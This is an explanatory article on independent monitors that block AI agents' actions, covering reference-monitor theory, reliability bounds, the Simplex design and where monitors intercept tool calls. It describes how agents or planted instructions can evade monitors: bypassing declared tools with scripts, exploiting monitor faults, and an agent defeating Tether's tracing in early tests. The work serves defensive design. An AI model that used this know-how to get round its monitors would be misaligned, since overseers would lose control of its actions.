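# Independent monitors that can block an AI agent's actions

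## What a blocking monitor is

A blocking monitor is a component outside an AI agent that evaluates each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and can block it. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools, files, accounts and networks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that, unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent can interact directly with services such as a flight-booking website and adapt to instructions that leave out many details.

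The idea of such a monitor is much older than language models. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. His panel thought the defences against outside intruders were more or less adequate, but worried about malicious users who already had legitimate access. An agent is in a similar position because it holds its user's permissions, reads web pages and messages from strangers, and does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those planted in that material (an attack called prompt injection). Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, call an agent that follows planted instructions a "confused deputy" because it serves the attacker while staying within the authority its user gave it.

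### An assistant under three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, imagines an assistant with two tools. One sends an email to an address and the other transfers an amount of money to a recipient. The assistant works under a policy, a written statement of which sequences of actions it may take, and this policy has three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
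- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in a day.
- Once the user revokes its permission, it sends nothing further.

A program can check the cap and the revocation exactly if it keeps a running total and has a reliable clock. The rule on personal data also requires judgment. Looking up an address on a list is easy, but someone or something has to decide whether the email's text contains personal data, and Ray expects any judge of that to make mistakes.

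### From the model's output to the world

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice. The model reads the invoice and produces a tool call, which is a single request to other software. This one names the transfer tool, the plumber and the amount. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application around the model reads the request, carries out the transfer and returns the result, and the model then decides what to request next.

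The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, defines the format of such requests. In its July 2026 version, each request has a header that names the tool and a body that carries the arguments, and the protocol keeps no session linking one call to the next. A monitor that receives a request to pay a plumber 200 can therefore apply the daily cap only if its own records include the 350 already sent to the same plumber that morning.

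A tool call can be checked in several ways between the request and its execution. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software should show the user what a call contains, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and keep a log. The tool's software must validate inputs, control access and limit how often anyone can call the tool. The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

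A blocking monitor belongs in the same gap. Ray's version can allow the action, block it, or substitute another. With a cap of 500 and 350 already paid, it could block the transfer of 200 or replace it with one of 150.

Whether a monitor can block an action depends on where the monitor runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of these calls only after they have finished, when a monitor inside the application can no longer block them.

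Hempel and colleagues sort effects by whether they can still be undone. A monitor can apply a file change to a provisional copy that only the agent sees, and discard the copy later. It can hold an outgoing message if the agent does not need the real answer, and give the agent a stand-in reply so that work continues. If the agent does need the real answer, the monitor must decide before the request goes out. Once an effect has reached an outside party, it is generally irreversible.

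Chan and colleagues use the word "rollback" for tools that void or undo what an agent has done. Most of their examples are internal to an organisation, such as a change to pay or to how a company manages its data. A bank may be able to reverse the plumber's payment, but an email can't be undone once a stranger has read it.

A monitor that enforces a quota also needs a rule for counting calls whose outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agent policies and a monitor that enforces them. The monitor counts every call it admits against the quota, even if nobody knows whether the call succeeded, and it rolls nothing back. Under this rule, if one of the assistant's transfers timed out, it would still count towards the day's cap. The user might find a legitimate second attempt refused, which is annoying, but leaving the first transfer uncounted would risk paying twice.

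### Prompts, sandboxes, logs and off switches

These safeguards differ from a monitor, although people often talk as if any of them could replace one. The differences are clear when an agent tries to email a customer's passport number to a stranger.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never send personal data to strangers", is advice to the model, and it sits in the same stream of text as every web page and message the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues grant that defences at this level make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions, but find that they provide no structural guarantee. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives the security reason for moving enforcement outside the model, which is that a model cannot verify a claim of authority from the text that reaches it through its memory. Chan and colleagues compare training and prompting to driving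 lessons, and external safeguards to traffic lights and speed cameras, and regard the two as complementary.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach but doesn't check how the agent uses that access. It could prevent the assistant from leaking the passport number by blocking its access to the customer files. But an assistant that answers customers may need both the files and the mail account, and a sandbox that allows both will let this email through.

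A log shows the company which number went to whom, but only after the email has been sent and it is too late to stop it. The company can use that information to apologize and to improve the next version of the rules.

An off switch stops the whole agent and doesn't check individual actions. Someone or something else therefore has to notice a problem first, and by then the agent may already have sent a harmful email.

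Only a blocking monitor acts on this particular email, after it is requested and before it is sent, and leaves the rest of the assistant's work alone. In practice, one system can do several of these jobs. Hempel and colleagues built a monitor that sits at the edge of a sandbox, records all of the agent's effects, and gives a human a chance to step in.

### The reference monitor

Anderson called his mechanism a reference monitor because it checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. In its simplest form, the list is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and an entry such as "read" or "write" where they meet. The assistant's daily cap is hard to fit into such a table because the right entry for the plumber changes with every payment.

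Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then checked a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these requirements. A hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could itself be considered the monitor, but with its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, which Anderson thought far too many to test completely. As evidence that the system did not resist tampering, he cited the exercises in which testers had broken in.

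For an agent, "always invoked" means that every action passes through the monitor, a property called complete mediation. Many monitors check only the tools that the agent's software declares. Hempel and colleagues object that complete mediation then becomes an assumption about how the system was set up, because a script that the agent writes and runs can act without calling any declared tool. If the assistant can run code that reaches the bank, for example, it can bypass a cap on its transfer tool. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) add in *Tether* that a single command line can touch files and the network in ways that are hard to predict from its text. Both groups therefore check the file and network operations themselves, whatever produced them. According to Anderson, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must then be tamper-proof and open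 to full analysis like the rest of it.

Tamper-proofing covers more than the monitor's code. Anderson included changes made by hand as well as by program, and an agent's monitor also depends on data that someone could change, including the approved list, the running totals, the clock and the record of who has given permission. If the assistant could add an address to the approved list, the rule on personal data would fail even though the monitor was working correctly. Under the design in *Agenra*, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values that the rules depend on or issue approvals. The path from the monitor to the tool needs the same protection as the monitor.

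Anderson meant "small enough" for people to prove the mechanism correct. The size that matters is that of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the monitor's guarantee to hold, which is usually much larger than the monitor. Sistla and colleagues list theirs as the host's operating-system kernel, the layer that traces what each command does, the driver that keeps file changes provisional, the network proxy, the code that infers the meaning of what the tracer saw, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean 4, the language in which they write policies. They can mechanically prove properties of a policy but not of the whole list, and their guarantee assumes a kernel without exploitable flaws and a sandbox without escapes. So the claim that a monitor is small and verified may apply much more to its rules than to the hardware and software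 they depend on.

Anderson also stated that his concept assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that somebody guards the machines and the lines between them, and that the hardware works. The assistant depends on the same assumptions. For example, its third rule does little good if the monitor cannot tell a revocation by the user from a message that only claims to cancel one.

### Independence and the power to halt

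An agent's monitor must also be independent of the agent, a requirement that Anderson's list does not spell out. A tamper-proof monitor can still make the wrong decision if it relies on what the agent tells it. Hempel and colleagues assume that an agent may try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an action. In their design, a fixed policy settles most cases and defers the rest to a language model or a human. Because the language model reads untrusted text, it is a target for planted instructions, so they keep it out of the trusted computing base and let it decide only deferred cases.

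The monitor can easily stay independent of the agent when it enforces the daily cap, because it takes the amount and recipient from the request that the bank will receive and the running total from its own records. Independence is harder for the rule on personal data, because the evidence is an email that the agent wrote.

The other demand is the power to halt the agent at once. A refusal stops one action and leaves the agent running. The system of Hempel and colleagues reports the refusal to the agent, and Ray stresses that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so a monitor that can only refuse individual actions may face a long series of new attempts. Under the assistant's third rule, the monitor must refuse every email and every transfer from the moment of revocation. The agent then has no further effect through those tools, even if the model keeps producing requests. This does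 not apply to calls the monitor has already released, and the halt may fall between paying the plumber and recording the payment in the accounts. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. Chan and colleagues list the graceful interruption of an agent among their open research questions.

People who accept all of these demands still disagree about what to build. Some favour a rule-based monitor, which follows rules that people write and gives the same answer to the same input and recorded state. They want it to change only when people review and install a new version, so that nothing the agent does can gradually retrain it. Others would use a trained model as the monitor, because no exact rule captures what counts as personal data. Sistla and colleagues, who build rule-based monitors, concede that some attacks are harmful only in their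 meaning, and that no formal rule can stop these without making the agent less useful. They also report that many production systems already use a second language model to review commands, but they object that such a reviewer is open to prompt injection and offers no formal guarantee. A third group puts isolation first, because they think it is better to limit what an agent can reach than to judge what it does there, though Hempel and colleagues hold that isolation is necessary but not sufficient. The choice depends on which harms a rule can define, whether a monitor can stay out of the agent's reach, and whether it can stop an agent in time.

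## The case for a simple monitor that does not learn

The argument for a simple monitor starts from the fact that many agents have internet access and all of them learn in some sense.

An agent that can send email or move money over the internet can harm people who have never heard of it. Internet access also lets strangers influence the agent through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice.

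Learning makes earlier tests a poor guide to how the assistant will behave. Suppose a company tries the assistant on ten thousand invoices and sees no wrongful payment. That result becomes much weaker evidence if the assistant has since changed, or if someone starts sending it invoices meant to fool it.

If tests can't settle whether the agent will behave, something outside the agent has to check its actions. Developers often build "guardrails" into the model itself, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why these are not enough. They depend on the same reading of the situation as the model's actions do, so a model that mistakes a planted instruction for the user's wish may well make the same mistake when it checks itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails can help, but they find it hard to argue that such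 guardrails are independent of the model, so nobody can guarantee the benefit.

If people distrust an agent because it learned its behaviour from examples and nobody can fully inspect the result, they have the same reason to distrust a monitor that learned the same way. So the monitor should follow rules that people wrote, and change only when people change it.

Bloomfield and Rushby recall a case in which internet access and learning together caused harm. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to get smarter by chatting with people. In less than a day, a group of malicious users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down.

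The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a trained monitor may deserve distrust and still catch most harmful actions, including many that no rule covers. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to show that a simple monitor offers something a trained one can't, and that depends on what problem learning causes.

### Two meanings of "learning"

"Learning" can mean that a developer trained a system once and then stopped changing it, or that the system keeps changing while people use it.

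An agent can change during use through its weights, its memory or its context. The weights are the numbers set during training, and if they change, the earlier tests were of a different model. Memory is what the agent stores from one task to the next, so an agent that passed its tests with an empty memory may behave differently after a month of work. Context is the text the model reads during the current task. It disappears afterwards, but it can contain planted instructions.

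Bloomfield and Rushby point out that any prediction from past tests assumes that the future will resemble the past. Software updates, accumulated state and exposure to attackers can all undermine that assumption, and an agent with changing weights, a growing memory and an internet connection has all three problems.

A model that its developer trained once and then froze avoids some of the problems of a model that keeps learning, because the company uses the same model that it tested. But nobody can explain in enough detail why the frozen model works, so nobody has a strong reason to expect it to work on inputs unlike the ones in the tests.

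In *RADICS* (2021), Wheatman, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic lights in a simulated two-by-two grid of streets. With 500 vehicles an hour entering at each of eight points, the network did around 10% better than a simple timer. When they cut the traffic to 100 vehicles an hour at seven of those points, which should have made the job easier, the average speed under the network fell to 3.42 metres per second, compared with 5.90 under the timer. They concede that they had not trained the network enough, but they expect any such system to have cases that its training missed.

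An agent's changes during use are a reason to think that old tests go out of date, while its opacity is a reason to think the tests were never enough. A trained monitor is also opaque, but it need not change during use. If its weights are frozen and it has no memory, it stays the same, though people still can't tell by inspecting it what it will do. A monitor that keeps adjusting to what it sees has both problems, and the agent it watches could gradually shift the monitor's standards.

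A rule-based monitor also changes in one way, because its running totals grow with every payment. But people wrote the exact rule for updating those totals, and they can check it.

### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby give the strongest version of the case, which rests more on the AI's opacity than on the internet or change in use. Both have a background in engineering critical computer systems. Their approach, which they call the "dependability perspective", is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers know how to verify. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness perspective", which means trying to make the AI itself reliable through careful training, internal guardrails and examination. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum and see merit in both.

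Their reason for distrust starts with the arithmetic of testing. Regulators require a catastrophic failure of an airliner to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one such failure in a billion hours.

If engineers test a system for some number of hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, they can claim only about an even chance that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing. Supporting a failure rate of one per billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

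Airliners do get certified, though, and their safety record supports the certificates. This is possible because engineers also know how the system works. They examine its design and construction until they are confident that it has few or no faults, which makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, they can expect ten times as many trouble-free hours as they have already seen.

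They also don't need to cover the whole life of the fleet on the first day. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to start, which takes about fourteen months on one machine or six weeks on ten. The first year's flying then serves as evidence for the second year's, and so on. Early passengers run a somewhat higher risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is acceptable as long as even the early risk is low enough.

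All of this depends on the initial confidence, which they don't think anyone can have in a neural network with billions of weights. Engineers can have it in a program that adds up payments and compares the sum with a cap, because they can read every line and perhaps prove the program correct.

An office assistant may not need as much assurance as an airliner, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many uses of AI need much less. They would call one failure in a thousand weak assurance and one in a million modest, and they allow that testing might be enough for uses that need only modest confidence. But the tests must then be a random sample of real use, and the results must be marked correctly. They say the usual AI benchmarks do not meet this standard. Sampling is even harder for an agent on the internet, because an attacker can choose inputs that were rare or absent when the company drew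 its sample.

Fixing each fault as it turns up doesn't necessarily help either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Phil Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which shows up once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each of which shows up once in 100 billion. Both systems go badly wrong about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's engineers have seen all of its faults and can repair them, but the second system's engineers have seen only 1% of theirs, so repairing those leaves it about as dangerous as before.

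### Assured guards

If nobody can show that the AI is free of faults, engineers can instead try to catch its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby call a component that does this a guard. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if engineers can verify the guard by conventional means and the guard uses no AI, either to perceive the situation or to decide what to do. A system is "unassuredly guarded" if its guard depends on AI, usually for perception.

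One example of an assuredly guarded system is an unmanned aircraft that an AI flies inside a geofence, a fixed region of airspace. If safety only requires the aircraft to stay inside, a conventional navigation system can give the guard the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over when the aircraft is about to leave. The guard needs no information about the AI's goals or how it makes decisions.

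A self-driving car is harder to protect with a simple monitor. The monitor can use the laws of motion to check whether a manoeuvre is safe, and engineers can verify that calculation. But it also needs the positions of other cars and pedestrians, which in most designs come from a trained network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor can approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

The assistant's daily cap is like the geofence, but the rule on personal data is like the car, because verifying the rule does little good if the system that reads the email misclassifies its contents.

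Designers can sometimes change the task so that an assured guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road. A company could likewise let its assistant pay only people the user has registered in advance. The assistant would be less useful, but the monitor could check the recipient exactly.

### The bound for a monitor that may be perfect

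A simple monitor also has a mathematical advantage. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives it for safety systems that combine a complex part with a very simple one. The paper starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was entirely correct. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that someone might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

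Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect component never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They derive their result for a pair of shutdown systems, then extend it to a monitor that watches a working system. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches an agent.

Let a demand be one occasion on which the agent has to act. Let p be the probability that the agent requests a harmful action on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could let a harmful action through. The system fails if a harmful action takes effect. For this to happen the agent must request the action and the monitor must miss it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the system can fail only if the monitor has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about a faulty monitor, namely that it misses every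 harmful action. This gives an upper limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(agent fails and monitor has a fault)

The right-hand side can be split into two factors:

P(agent fails, given that the monitor has a fault) × q

The last step is an assumption of independence. If a fault in the monitor makes no difference to how often the agent fails, the first factor is simply p, and so:

P(system fails) ≤ p × q

If an agent requests a harmful action once in a thousand demands (p = 0.001) and the monitor has a 1% chance of containing a fault (q = 0.01), the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

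This figure is an average over monitors that might have been built. Over a million demands, the agent requests about 1,000 harmful actions, and on average at most ten of them take effect. But for a company with one monitor, there is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and none takes effect, and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case as many as 1,000 might.

A trained monitor barely lowers the bound. Nobody would claim that a trained model never makes a mistake, so q for such a monitor is close to 1 and the bound is close to p. This is true even if the monitor catches most of the agent's harmful actions.

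Multiplying the two failure rates instead doesn't solve the problem, because the failures may not be independent. If an agent and a trained monitor each fail once in a thousand times, both may fail together more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Some cases are harder than others, and if one program gets a case wrong, the other is more likely to get it wrong too. A correct figure requires the monitor's miss rate on the harmful actions that this agent requests, and those actions may be too rare to provide a decent sample.

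Even with a simple monitor, the agent and the monitor can share a mistake. Suppose somebody types 5,000 instead of 500 as the daily cap, both in the assistant's instructions and in the monitor's policy. The monitor will then enforce the wrong cap. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes common to both parts and suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the total comes to about 0.00002, twice the original figure. If p and q both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, then, checking the policy for mistakes helps more than improving the monitor.

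Nobody knows p and q exactly, so the result is uncertain too. Littlewood and Povyakalo address this problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby describe one of the resulting rules as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". By this rule, someone who is 95% confident that p is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that q is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

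The evidence for a small q comes from analysis, proof and testing. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole component. People have to establish q again for each new version, which is a good argument for a monitor that seldom changes.

A monitor can also be "perfect", in the sense that it works exactly as designed, and still do the wrong thing. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times. One of its monitors checked whether a data line was working and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did not malfunction. Its designers had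 chosen a poor test for a broken data line.

An attempt to avoid false alarms can also disable a monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component could detect low fuel, but the computer that warned the crew ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from arriving. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to spare the crew unnecessary warnings. The false-block rate matters for an agent's monitor too, because people who tire of refusals may look for ways to overrule it.

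### An agent that exploits a fault

The independence assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where nothing searches for flaws in the shutdown system, but much less reasonable for an agent. An agent whose action is blocked may try a different one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the monitor may plant instructions that exploit it. In either case, the agent requests harmful actions more often when the monitor has a fault, and the actions it requests are the ones the monitor misses.

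The first factor in the derivation was the probability that the agent fails, given that the monitor has a fault. If the agent exploits any such fault on one demand in ten, this factor is about 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.001. If the agent exploits the fault on every demand, the factor is 1 and the bound equals q. With q = 0.01, that is one failure in a hundred demands, a thousand times the original bound.

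The bound never rises above q, because a perfect monitor has no fault to exploit. The monitor therefore keeps some guaranteed value even against a hostile agent, but the agent's record of good behaviour no longer strengthens that guarantee. Littlewood and Rushby think that values of q between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for very simple and thoroughly analysed components. But q has to cover the whole trusted computing base, not just the rules, and on an ordinary computer that includes so much software that possible perfection is harder to claim.

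A monitor that doesn't learn gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a fault remains until people install a new version, and it can affect every agent monitored by the faulty one. But once people know about the fault, they can find its cause, correct it and check the correction. With a trained monitor, they may be able to train away one failure without knowing whether similar ones remain.

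### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used simple components to keep complex ones in check long before AI agents existed. One well-known design is the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), the architecture's purpose was to let operators safely change a control system's software while the system was running.

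A Simplex system switches between two controllers, one that performs well but isn't fully trusted and a simpler one that has been thoroughly checked. Lui Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's paper also compares this approach with building several different versions of a program. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, Foo reports Sha's conclusion that a simple and reliable core matters more than how different the versions are.

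The traffic-light experiment of Wheatman and colleagues used a design of this type. The neural network controlled the lights, and a monitor switched control to the timer when the average speed of all cars fell below 4 metres per second. A second monitor simulated the near future and could trigger the switch earlier. The network regained control only once the measured and predicted speeds were both above 5 metres per second and at least a minute had passed. Without such a delay, the system might switch back and forth between the two controllers.

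The table gives average speeds in metres per second. The unusual traffic lasted for 5 minutes of a run of about 42 minutes.

| Controller | Whole run | Usual traffic, before | Unusual traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 |
| Neural network alone | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 |
| Network with the speed monitor | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 |
| Network with both monitors | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 |

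Over the whole run, the network with both monitors did better than either controller alone. During the unusual traffic it still did worse than the timer, because the monitors took a while to detect the problem. This was one small simulation, and the researchers chose traffic they knew the network handled badly, so the results illustrate how the design works, not how much it would help on real streets.

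Wheatman and colleagues state two conditions for their method, and both are a problem for agents. One is that no single decision may lead to total failure, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars. It also rules out waiting for signs of trouble in an assistant, because a single email containing a customer's passport number already does the harm.

The other condition is a fallback that people know to be safe, or at least already accept. A traffic light, for example, can fall back on its timer. For most of an office assistant's tasks, the obvious fallback is to do nothing and ask the user. That works for a plumber's invoice, which can wait, but an agent can't safely leave some tasks half done.

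### When the monitor needs trained perception

The main objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby raise themselves and take seriously, is that many guards can't do their job without trained perception. For a self-driving car, the obvious guard without AI is an emergency brake that reacts to anything solid ahead. It is crude, and forward collisions are only one danger among many. A study they mention sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. Such a brake can also make the car drive worse, because the main system may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre that would trigger it.

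A monitor with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but it would need a trained network, and then nobody could verify it. More sensors don't necessarily help. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, something else, a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path.

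Bloomfield and Rushby reply with a combination of layers, diversity and narrow operating conditions.

The layers follow the example of nuclear plants, where one system runs the reactor, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the main AI would drive, a separate safety system with its own trained perception would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would back up both. If the main system decides to drive over a cardboard box on the road, neither the safety system nor the brake can identify the object. The brake would stop the car abruptly, but the safety system detects the object earlier and changes lanes. Only the brake has to meet the strict standard of proof, and the safety system makes it rarely needed.

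Diversity means that the layers should use different sensors or different software, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diversity justifies only modest confidence, because they see no feasible way to prove that two trained systems fail independently, and because some situations are hard for any system. They think modest confidence is enough for a layer whose job is to reduce the demands on the brake.

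The brake can be less crude if each guard covers only a narrow set of operating conditions. A guard for slow traffic could use radar and the brakes, while a guard for the motorway could use cameras to look further ahead, process the images without AI and reduce the speed. Each guard has a limited job that engineers can verify. The car then also needs a reliable detector to recognise which conditions it is in, but this is much easier than recognising everything on the road.

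Engineers can apply the same approach to the assistant's rule on personal data. The counterpart of the emergency brake is a rule that blocks every email to an address that is not on the approved list, whatever the email contains. Engineers can verify that rule, but it blocks many harmless messages. A trained model could read each draft first and suggest that the assistant remove a passport number or ask the user to approve the recipient, so that the strict rule blocks fewer emails. The company could also add a separate mode for invoices, in which the assistant can fill in only a name, an amount and a date, and the monitor can check every field.

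The reply works less well as the agent's job becomes broader. If the assistant has to write freely to strangers, the strict rule would block its work, and if the company removes the rule, only the trained layer remains. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their designs offer less assurance for general-purpose systems, whose dangers are harder to list in advance and whose surroundings are harder to perceive. In their example, someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, and its guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker who wants better English from a student who wants to hide plagiarism.

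## How rule-based monitors are built and what they achieve

A rule-based monitor intercepts an agent's request, works out what the request would do, and compares that with its policy and its record of earlier actions. Published designs differ most in where they intercept requests, because this determines what information the monitor can get about an action.

### Where to intercept

The easiest place to put a monitor is inside the agent's own software. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing safety rules and attaches its monitor to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The monitor can step in before each action, after each result, and when the agent declares its task finished. Before an action, it can read the tool's name and arguments, the user's original request and the history of the run, but it can't see what a script does after the agent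 starts it.

A tool gateway is a separate service that checks tool calls before they reach the tools. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines a gateway with a small library in the agent's software. The library catches each tool call and sends it to the gateway, while the agent waits for the answer. One gateway can serve many agents, so it could enforce the payment cap even if two assistants pay the same plumber. But Yuan and colleagues state that their system does not defend against calls that bypass the library. Such calls would fail if the gateway also held the bank password and made the transfers itself.

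*Progent* (2025) restricts an agent to the tool calls that its task needs. Developers can install it as a wrapper around the tools, as a layer in the agent's framework, or as a proxy between the agent and the model.

A monitor in the operating system has less information about the agent's task but more about the effects of the agent's actions. Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, traces the requests that programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or connect to another machine. It also sends outgoing traffic through a network proxy, which holds each request until the monitor decides whether to allow it. Tracing stops when the main command ends, so the monitor can't track programs that keep running in the background. It also can't interpret what a query does inside a database. A stricter version of the policy forbids both such background programs and database queries.

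| Interception point | What the monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Tool, arguments, user's request, history of the run | Anything a script or program does outside the framework |
| Tool gateway | Tool and arguments, from every connected agent | Calls by another route, and effects inside a tool |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, whatever caused them | The purpose of an action and the meaning of the data |
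| Network | Destination, and content if the monitor can decrypt it | Local changes, such as a deleted file |

Different rules for the assistant need to be checked at different interception points. A monitor at the gateway can read a transfer of 200 to the plumber. A monitor in the operating system can detect only that a program is sending encrypted data to the bank's address, so it can't distinguish a transfer of 200 from one of 20,000. But if the assistant runs a script that copies the customer file, the operating system monitor can detect the copying, while the gateway monitor may receive only a request to run a script.

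### From a command to an event

A typed tool call, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount, needs little preparation before a monitor can check it. The monitor has to put the call in a standard form, so that a plumber's name and account number count as one recipient and an amount in dollars isn't mistaken for the same number of euros. It must also check the exact values that the bank will receive.

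A shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system which programs to run, is much harder to check because its wording may not reveal its effects.

Some monitors search a command's text for signs of danger. Yuan and colleagues' monitor extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for actions such as tampering with a database query or reading password files. This is fast, but it judges a command by how it looks. In a test of 500 harmless calls, the monitor refused six, all ordinary database queries that resembled a known attack because they contained an "or" condition. Wang and colleagues also inspect source code in some of their checks, and concede that following the data through the program would be more accurate.

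Sistla and colleagues instead run the command on a provisional copy of the files and watch what it does. The monitor traces the command's requests to the kernel, which can number in the thousands, and translates them into eleven kinds of event, including reads, writes, copies, uploads and gains in privileges. It releases a network request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. At the end, it either makes the file changes permanent or discards them.

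The kernel requests don't show how data moved inside a program, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, the monitor treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak.

An error in the translation would undermine even a perfect policy. To check for such errors, Sistla and colleagues generated random test programs whose correct interpretation they knew. They also had an agent try to defeat the monitor on ten small tasks. At first the agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts because the tracing missed some file operations. After three rounds of testing and repair, it no longer succeeded. This is encouraging, but ten tasks can't show that no gaps remain.

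### Writing the policy

A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, one or more checks and a response. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A non-programmer could read this rule, but somebody still has to write the program that decides who counts as family, which is most of the difficulty. Another example check is whether a message contains sensitive information, which raises the same problem as the assistant's rule on personal data.

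Progent's policies follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for its task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the rules as allowing or forbidding a tool under stated conditions, with an optional fallback for a refused call. To pay one invoice, for example, the assistant might be allowed to send the plumber up to 200 but not to send email.

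A company can't write a new policy by hand for every invoice, so Progent can use a language model to write the rules for each request and update them during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that planted instructions in a tool's output might cause an update to loosen the rules, but *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) says that an attack on Progent cannot silently widen what the agent may do. Even if *ConfGuard* is right, letting a model rewrite the policy during the task gives up much of the advantage of a non-learning monitor, because people no longer review each version.

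In Tether, a rule names an event and a condition, and allows or denies the event depending on whether the condition holds. If two rules conflict, the denial takes precedence. Policy writers can also mark part of a policy as required, so that no other rule can override it.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean 4 to prove seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. Each property holds over any sequence of events. One is that data marked as secret never enters the agent's context if none is there at the start. A language model helped find the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect proofs.

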